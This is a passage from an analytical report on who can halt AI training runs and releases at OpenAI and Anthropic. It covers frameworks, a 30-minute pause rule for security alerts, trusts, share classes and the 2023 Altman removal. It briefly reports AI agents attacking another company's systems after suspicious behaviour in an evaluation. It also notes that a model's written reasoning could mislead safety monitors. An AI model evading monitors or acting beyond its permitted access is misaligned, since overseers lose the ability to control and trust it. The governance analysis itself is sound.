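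OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. In August 2026 it had to apply the old text to a model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out" Critical ability and that it was pausing Astra activities that did not meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development, as the framework required. The framework uses the word "halt", so someone at OpenAI had interpreted the clause, but neither account identifies that person.

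OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also leaves unclear who can stop a training run. Its top tier for cyberattacks closely matches the Critical definition but includes no order to halt development. Under the framework, a model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the document does not name the approver. For details of who decides on deployment, it refers readers to the 2025 framework. It does list who may propose changes to its own text: the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership.

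When it published that document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI's word was "evolve". On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, and none is a new framework. The 2025 text therefore seems to have remained in force into November, while OpenAI announced newer rules in blog posts. OpenAI can change those newer rules without following the framework's amendment procedure, which at least requires a recommendation from the SAG.

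### Thirty minutes to prove that an alert is false

The most important of these newer rules gives staff much lower in the hierarchy the power to stop work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes software that monitors reinforcement-learning runs and tests in which a model uses tools. Detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

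Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, had the same rule. At two in the morning, its monitoring software detects a model trying to reach a server that should be off limits. The alert should reach Joan, who runs the safety tests, by half past two, because OpenAI's target for issuing alerts is also 30 minutes. Joan and her colleagues study the logs until three and still can't tell whether the model has broken a rule or the software has flagged a harmless action. So they pause the run, and they don't need to wake Alice, the chief executive, to do it.

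The most important feature of the 30-minute rule is that a training run stops when people don't know whether an alert is real. Ordinarily, the run would continue. To keep it going, a researcher has to prove "conclusively" within half an hour that the alert is false, which is a high bar.

On paper, these teams come closer to halt authority than anyone else in OpenAI's safety documents, including the SAG, because they can stop training without anyone's consent. But they can do so only in response to an apparent security violation. A test showing that a model has become dangerously capable wouldn't trigger this authority. OpenAI applies the monitoring only to training and tests that involve tools, and only for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, though the requirement for Astra is wider. Pretraining would fall outside the monitoring because it doesn't normally involve tools.

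"Expected to" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the teams must pause or only that OpenAI thinks they will. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported more firmly that the procedures call for the teams to pause immediately. Neither account covers what happens if the security team wants to pause and the research team, whose work would stop, is sure the alert is false. With three teams paged at once, each may also assume that another will act, as Leveson and Thomas warn.

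The monitoring can also fail. It relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and if that reasoning misled the monitors, the 30-minute period would never start. Fortune notes that research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, has found that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is trying to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it.

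In the table below, "not named" means that OpenAI's documents on the decision identify no holder of the power.

| Power | Release | Critical halt | Security alert in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | SAG | SAG, by implication | Monitoring software raises the alert |
| Decide | Chief executive or designated person | Chief executive, by implication | Safety, security and research teams |
| Overrule | Board | Board | Not named |
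| Carry out | Not named | Not named | The same teams, with Control Room since November 2026 |
| Permit a restart | Chief executive, by implication | Not named | Not named |

The blanks in the last column matter because a one-night pause has little effect on a run. If the chief executive can end the pause the next morning, the teams can interrupt a run, but the chief executive still decides whether it continues.

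### Anthropic's second signature

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff reported to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) on whether a new model had reached a capability threshold. The two then decided together whether it had and whether to release it. Before going ahead with a release, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects directors. The RSO's duties also included approving decisions about training.

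This differs from OpenAI's design. Because the decision belonged to two people, it seems to have needed both to agree, which would have given the RSO something like the veto that the SAG lacks. The policy set out no procedure for a disagreement, however. Anthropic's chief executive also couldn't change the rules alone. He and the RSO proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The board also heard about a release before it happened, in time for an objection to be useful.

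How well a second signature works as a check depends on who signs. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. As a co-founder, he is harder for a chief executive to remove than a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group on a one-year term. But he also helped build the models and owns part of the company, so he is hardly a disinterested judge of whether it should stop.

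Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to pausing training if a model outran the required safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, withdrew that binding promise. This would have moved power within the company even if every job title stayed the same. Under a binding rule, the people who find that a model has crossed a threshold also set off the halt, whereas without one they only advise whoever decides whether to stop. The promise was arguably never very binding, because the board could amend it, as it did. But the amendment was public and Anthropic had to defend it, while a company without such a rule can decide not to halt without announcing anything.

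Risk reports, in which a developer describes the dangers of its models and explains why it considers them acceptable, now serve some of the purposes that the thresholds used to serve. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the company maintained that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. How much the report restrains the company depends on who checks that it follows those safeguards. The restraint is weaker if the people who want to continue training also make that judgment.

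The best evidence on who decides at Anthropic now may be Amodei's remark that the company would extend its November 2026 delay if *he* was not satisfied with progress on security. He would be less likely to put it that way if the board or RSO made that judgement. The remark is still weak evidence, because chief executives often speak for decisions other people made.

### Who "we" are in a system card

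System cards occasionally show who made a decision. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini records that the SAG reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the High threshold. This supports the framework's account of who makes findings, but it doesn't show who approved the release, or whether the SAG's view would have prevailed if it had found that either model did reach the threshold.

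The documents are vaguer about who makes most decisions. When Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its announcement began with "we have activated". OpenAI's post of 7 August on Astra says the company reached its conclusion "last night", but refers to the people who reached it only as "us". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that warning signs during reinforcement learning feed into decisions about whether to continue or modify training, but doesn't identify who makes those decisions.

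The pattern extends beyond these two companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, treats the conditions for halting and the arrangements for accountability as separate elements, and companies tend to write them separately too. OpenAI's instruction to halt is in a table near the front of its framework, while its list of who decides what is in an appendix that never mentions halting development. Meta's framework says "we will stop development" but likewise doesn't connect that commitment to who decides. A framework can therefore include both elements without saying who decides to halt.

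OpenAI's internal record of deployment decisions is more complete than what it publishes. In its framework, the company commits to publishing its reasoning for a deployment decision, with redactions where necessary, but does not commit to naming the person who made it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An employee could therefore compare the recommendation with the release that followed and find out whether the chief executive had overruled the SAG.

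## Who has the last word under charters, trusts and agreements with attorneys general?

A company can rewrite its safety framework, so the people who choose its directors ultimately decide whether the framework stays in place. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints the business's directors, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, but the founders and employees can reportedly overrule it together. The evidence for both arrangements comes mainly from charters, share terms, a stock-market prospectus and OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general.

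Legal documents are stronger evidence of formal authority than a blog post. A certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with a state, binds the company's directors, and investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus. These documents can prove who elects and removes directors and who must consent to rule changes, but not who would stop a training run on a given night, because they deal with votes and appointments, which usually take days or weeks.

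Suppose a trust elects most of the directors at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer. On a Friday night Alice, the chief executive, refuses to stop a dangerous training run. The trustees find out on Monday and replace two directors the following week. The new board orders Alice to stop the run and she obeys, but by then it has continued for ten days. Alice might have stopped the run that Friday to keep her job if she had expected the trustees to use their power, but no charter would show that kind of influence.

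### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI has been a Delaware nonprofit since 2015. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI's mission makes "all of humanity" its beneficiary, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. This allowed Attorney General Kathy Jennings to review OpenAI's restructuring plan, which at first would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI instead put the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit in control of it.

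OpenAI's October 2025 terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company and in Delaware's statement of no objection, which Attorney General Jennings's office summarised. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would own only about a quarter of the business. The foundation controls the business through a special class of shares, Class N.

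As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. Both states' texts use "sole" for appointing directors but not for removing them, so they leave open whether other shareholders could also remove a director. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

The memorandum also quotes a list from the corporation's certificate of incorporation. The corporation needs the Foundation's written consent to:

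- change its governance guidelines or its mission
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create most other kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

Nothing on this list concerns a model, but another part of the certificate does affect decisions about models. On safety and security issues, it requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

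A director of an ordinary company could vote for a risky launch because a delay would lose customers, but a director at OpenAI may not use that reason. She could still vote for the launch by arguing that a delay would let a less careful rival get ahead and so harm the mission. The rule limits directors' reasons more than their decisions, and outsiders can rarely check those reasons.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, considers this rule the most important concession the states won. It rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" because of the year's security incidents. Those incidents are evidence of poor safety practice, but they don't show that any director put profit first.

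### Does the safety committee's power reach training?

Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

This makes the committee more powerful than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests. The framework predates the restructuring and lets only the full board reverse the chief executive's decision. A September 2026 review by the coalition Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had still not updated the framework to include the committee's power to stop a deployment.

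No clause in the memorandum mentions halting a training run. One clause has the committee oversee "safety and security processes and practices" for model development as well as deployment, but overseeing a process is weaker than stopping a run. Under the same paragraph, the committee was to have "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. The corporation and the nonprofit were to set out this right in a contract. Starting a large training run, or resuming one after a security incident, could well be such an action. If so, the committee could prevent it by withholding approval. Letting a run continue is less obviously an action that needs approval, so the right might not help the committee end a run already under way.

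The wording gives two further reasons to doubt that the committee can halt training. First, the memorandum ties the approval right to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes that practice as including the authority to delay a release, and doesn't mention stopping training. Second, the phrase "up to and including" suggests that halting a release was the most drastic measure the parties considered. An analyst should therefore label the committee's halt power "stated explicitly" for releases and, at most, "stated implicitly" for training.

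The contract might settle who has the last word. OpenAI agreed to give it to California's attorney general, but according to Not For Private Gain, the company has disclosed nothing about the contract and has not explained which decisions it counts as safety and security matters.

The committee answers to the nonprofit's board, which set out the committee's powers in a written resolution of 15 September 2024. The memorandum allows those powers to be changed, since it requires the nonprofit to notify California before making a material change, but it doesn't give the attorney general a veto. A San Francisco court would have to resolve any dispute between the two sides over the agreement. On paper, the nonprofit's board therefore has the last word at OpenAI, but almost all its members, including Sam Altman, the chief executive, also sit on the corporation's board, which it oversees.

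### Who sits on the committee, and what it has done

The Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman when OpenAI formed it in May 2024, spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The 2025 agreements kept the committee in the nonprofit and barred its chair from the corporation's board. They name only Kolter, so outsiders have to track the other members through announcements.

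Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having a member who has publicly taken that position makes the committee less likely to approve everything put before it, though he can't impose a halt on his own.

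Christiano's appointment may also have fulfilled OpenAI's promise to ensure, within a year of the restructuring, that a second director besides Kolter sat only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026). That satisfies Delaware's version of the promise, which requires two nonprofit directors who don't serve on the corporation's board. California's version requires a "current" nonprofit director. Read strictly, that excludes Christiano, who was not yet a director in October 2025. But counting him would fit the clause's purpose, which is to make the two boards less alike.

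People disagreed from the start about whether the nonprofit's control was real. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. Even the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics at Not For Private Gain, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

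Kolter gave better evidence in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had delayed a model many other times just by asking for more information before its final review. He added that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter took part in these decisions and testified about them in court, though he has an interest in presenting his committee as effective. The informal delays are especially informative because, if the committee's questions hold up a launch, staff must be treating its review as a required step, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires only the chief executive's consent. This weakens Weissman's argument considerably. But the testimony doesn't describe a dispute, so it can't show whether the committee would prevail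 over a chief executive determined to launch. Kolter's word "requested" is also weaker than the memorandum's "require".

The memorandum lets the committee's chair, Kolter, attend all the corporation's board and committee meetings and receive whatever information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they learn about safety and security. This partly makes up for the reports to directors that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025. But this clause doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about problems that managers haven't told the corporation's directors about.

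In June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious behavior by AI agents to a security evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". About two weeks later, agents attacked another company's systems. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether anyone had informed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the earlier problems. People far below the board decided not to stop the evaluation, and none of the restructuring papers identifies them.

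The SSC's members also work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the business. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee has formal authority but may seldom know enough to overrule anyone. The Foundation could address this under the memorandum, which entitles it to reasonable use of the corporation's employees and models without charge. The Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree.

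### The trust and the founders at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement became much clearer when the company prepared to sell shares to the public. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, known as Form S-1, to the US securities regulator on 1 June 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and published a full version in the autumn. The prospectus describes five classes of shares, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* sets out:

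| Class | Main holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Strategic partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of issues |

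The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a single Class T share that lets it elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders can use their own share to decide who fills the other three seats. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the seven founders decide by majority vote how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote all the public shareholders on general matters.

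The trust doesn't run the company's daily operations, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes. To stop a training run against the chief executive's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three and order a halt, or dismiss the chief executive if he refused. A board majority may not be enough, since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but had to take him back within days. This route would also be far too slow for an emergency, though it could stop a launch planned months ahead.

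### How strong is the trust?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety commitments for years, argued that Anthropic's trust might be much weaker than it sounded. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe but didn't disclose how large the supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman pointed out that nobody could judge the trust's strength without that number, and that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it easily. The agreement behind the trust also let the company, and groups of large, long-standing stockholders, act to enforce it.

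The purpose clause in Anthropic's incorporation papers sets a goal for directors but doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model. Stein-Perlman obtained the papers from Delaware, and Willison (2026) quotes the passages on the company's purpose. In 2021 this was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions changed this to humanity's "long term benefit".

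Another doubt was whether the trust would ever use its right to elect directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that directors appointed by the trust now formed a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, reviewed the trust's influence before the share sale and concluded, only with qualifications, that it really elects a majority. The prospectus removes most of the doubt about the trust's legal right to do so, but it doesn't show how independently the trustees choose directors.

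The prospectus also changes the argument about who could override the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also notes that Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no vote. Stein-Perlman's fear that big investors could take over the trust is therefore less pressing. The main threat to the trust's independence now comes from the founders and employees, whom it would have to restrain if they wanted to press on with a dangerous model.

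Whether this makes the trust weak depends partly on the employees. According to Mowshowitz, their Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. If the founders tried to override the trust to release a model that many employees thought dangerous, the employees might refuse to support them. But they might also side with the founders, since a halt could reduce the value of their shares and charitable gifts.

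In the filing quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic defends allowing changes as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Under the filing, directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit if someone outside the mission acquired the trust's share. But because the founders can overrule the trust with their employees' help, it is a weaker check on them than its four board seats suggest. There is still a reasonable case for some override, since trustees can make mistakes and nobody has much experience with a trust that controls an AI company's board.

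If fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' share and the employees' shares. This would presumably end the coalition that can overrule the trust. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes hostile takeovers harder.

Even a strong trust would need directors who understood the dangers. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. KSL reported that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee includes two, Kolter and Christiano. KSL's account doesn't mention any power for Anthropic's committee to halt a release, so an analyst should record that no evidence of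 one was found. The committee's charter could show whether it has that power, if Anthropic publishes it, as listed companies often do.

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its public benefit purpose. They can therefore weigh lost revenue when they consider a halt, which OpenAI's directors are not allowed to do. Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, but the warning doesn't oblige directors to put safety first.

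A prospectus also does not reliably predict what managers will do next. Anthropic announced its November pretraining delay only eleven days after its shares began trading, although Mowshowitz understood the filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own.

OpenAI has no comparable public filing. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain wrote that the company was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and asked it to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the SSC's contract would survive the sale. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice to California before the Foundation consents to any material reduction in the Class N rights. It requires only "advance notice" of a change to the SSC's authority, with no minimum number of days.

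## What did the removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 show about real authority?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. The charter and bylaws established who could dismiss Altman, but an analyst relying on them would probably have been wrong about who would be running the company a week later.

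### Five days

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware in December 2015, made it a non-stock corporation, so it had no shareholders who could vote directors out. Its bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The majority could do this without warning or a formal meeting. Investors had put money into a business that the nonprofit controlled, and had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

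That board had shrunk from eight members in 2019 to six. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so Altman could be removed only if Sutskever and all three independent directors agreed, which they did.

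On Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman lost his board seat but was supposed to keep his job, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that she used the position to push for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

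Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI according to Fortune (2024), announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. Good Morning America reported that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft was ready to employ them too. Many also hoped to sell some shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more, and a mass departure would have wrecked the deal. Nobody has shown how much the money mattered compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at directors who would not explain themselves.

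Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. The New York Times' *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI’s chief executive* credited his return to a campaign by his allies, employees and investors. D'Angelo was the only existing director who stayed on the board.

Only the board had the right to reverse its decision, and throughout the five days it had the votes to refuse. Sutskever changed sides and signed the staff letter, but the other three of the four remaining directors were still a majority. They agreed to reinstate Altman although they could legally have kept refusing. In Wu and colleagues' terms, four directors were a sufficient group for dismissing Altman, but keeping him out also required several hundred employees to stay at the company.

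### From a press statement to sworn testimony

The people who made the decision wrote the board's statement, so it is good evidence of the reason they chose to give. It gives no examples to support that reason, and it claims that the dismissal followed "a deliberative review process", which later evidence contradicts.

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. They delivered their report in March 2024, but the company published only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted.

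According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary also says the directors rushed the decision without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and did not expect it to destabilise the company. It says the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Many people had suspected at the time that such concerns were behind it, partly because of a reported staff letter about a research project called Q*.

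The summary criticises the old board and doesn't say that Altman deserved dismissal, but it also doesn't clear him of the charge that he lacked candor. That makes it more believable than a plain exoneration would be. Still, the committee that released it belonged to a board that took over as part of the deal for Altman's return, and outsiders can't tell what the committee left out.

Toner gave her own account on a podcast in May 2024, where she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Daily Journal reported that she repeated the claim under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, the 2024 lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, quoted Toner as saying she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Directors who learn of a launch from social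 media have no chance to stop it, so this episode is better evidence of who could halt a release than most of the quarrel over Altman's character.

Toner repeated her account under oath, which makes lying riskier, but it is still the account of one witness. McCauley's deposition offers some corroboration. She testified that the nonprofit structure depended on executives keeping the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). However, she and Toner had acted together, and both had an interest in justifying what they did.

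Sutskever's testimony changed the account of Altman's removal most. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken on 1 October 2025, he described writing a 52-page memo for the independent directors at their request and sending it as a disappearing email. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

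Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, though the decision looked sudden to the public. He said he waited because it wasn't feasible until several directors had left and most of the remaining ones were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He also said the final process was "rushed", which he put down to the board's inexperience.

Murati had supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots and much of the case against Altman, yet within days she campaigned to bring him back. At the trial she testified that he had told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever said he had signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reported. From their public behavior that Monday, both appeared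 to believe in Altman. Some of the hundreds of others who signed may have had similar doubts about him.

### What witnesses still dispute

The allegation most relevant to who can stop a release concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo had a section on the episode and on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which reviewed releases. In his deposition, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He had relied on Murati and had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented.

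David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's expert on nonprofits, testified that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The Mendocino Voice also reported that he charged $1,500 an hour. His testimony helps show what a nonprofit board ought to do, but because he assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts, it isn't evidence of what Altman did.

Altman denies the broader charge. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy. DW reported that, when asked, he said he didn't think he had misled people in business. The former directors and Murati have said otherwise under oath. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as lying, since Sutskever included Altman telling him and a colleague conflicting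 things about how the company would be run.

Accounts of that weekend are also incomplete. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He thought Toner was the director most supportive of the merger, but he didn't know which side had approached the other first. He also remembered executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the company's mission. In the public excerpts, he doesn't explain why the board gave in.

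Ilya Sutskever had conflicting interests when he testified. He had helped dismiss Altman and later founded a competing company, but he still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. The most credible part of his testimony is therefore his admissions that reflect badly on him, such as his failure to check Murati's claims.

The court did not resolve any of this. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk had wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone. The court also dismissed his claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026).

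The verdict form covered only the time limit, so the jurors did not rule on the allegations. The verdict neither confirmed nor rejected the testimony, and OpenAI's victory isn't evidence that Altman kept his directors informed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

### Why an informed board can still lose

The testimony about uninformed directors fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a subordinate in effect decides when he is informed and his superior is not. This happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is. If OpenAI's board informed itself in one case out of five (*E* = 0.2) and its chief executive in nine out of ten (*e* = 0.9), he would in effect decide 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72).

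The board and the chief executive each choose how much effort to put into becoming informed. Let *B* be what the board gains from its own preferred option, *α* the fraction of *B* it can expect from the chief executive's preferred option, and *e* the probability that he has a proposal. An informed board gets *B*. An uninformed board approves any proposal he makes and expects *αeB*, so it gains (1 − *αe*)*B* by becoming informed. If *e* is 0.9 and the board trusts him almost completely, with *α* at 0.9, the gain is only 0.19*B*. If *α* falls to 0.3, the gain is 0.73*B*, nearly four times as much. This is roughly what happened at OpenAI, where directors who had begun to distrust Altman asked Sutskever for screenshots.

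The model also gives a possible reason for a chief executive to tell his board little. Let *β* be the fraction of his own best outcome that he can expect when the board picks its favorite. He benefits from helping the board become better informed only if *β* is greater than *e*. If *e* = 0.9, he would want his directors better informed only if he agreed with them almost perfectly. Toner's testimony is consistent with this explanation, but it is also consistent with carelessness about keeping the board informed.

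By 17 November the directors believed they knew enough, and they used their formal authority. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, their decision would have stood, because an informed superior always gets her way. Aghion and Tirole don't let the subordinate quit, since they assume the superior's choices never leave him worse off than doing nothing. They note that quitting would matter in a variant where her choice hurts him badly. At OpenAI, hundreds of subordinates could leave at once, investors could withhold money, and one of those investors could hire the people who left.

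If a board decision survives opposition from staff and investors with probability *s*, the board prevails with probability *s* × *E*. If they would undo half of its decisions, a board with an *E* of 0.2 would prevail in 10 per cent of cases, and even a perfectly informed board would prevail only half the time. Better reporting to directors raises *E* but may not raise *s*.

One way Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority is to find out who in an organisation gets courted. In November 2023 Microsoft was courting Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and it had little reason to court the directors.

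### Did the board have power?

One explanation is that the board never had effective power over anything that staff and investors cared about. Fortune (2023) reported during the crisis that investors had little formal say but a lot of influence, because they provided the capital. Musk alleged in his complaint, published in HackerNoon (2024), that Microsoft and Altman had forced most of the directors out, but the court never ruled on that allegation.

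The settlement counts somewhat against this explanation, because a board with no power at all probably wouldn't have obtained the terms it did. Altman returned as chief executive but didn't regain his board seat until March 2024, after the WilmerHale review. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board.

Others think the board had power and used it badly. MacLellan (2023) took this view in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, written during the crisis. WilmerHale's findings on the board's haste and lack of notice support it, as does Sutskever's admission that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Shear's threat to resign shows that evidence mattered to at least one person whose cooperation the board needed. If the directors had checked the memo, lined up a successor who supported them and explained their decision to staff, they might have prevailed.

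The board made serious mistakes, but a more careful board might still have lost. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both ended up backing Altman's return, so evidence alone would probably not have won over the rest of the staff either. Some of the board's mistakes may also have resulted from its weakness. Sutskever kept the plan secret because he thought Altman would defeat it if he found out, and that secrecy ruled out the consultation that the lawyers later found missing.

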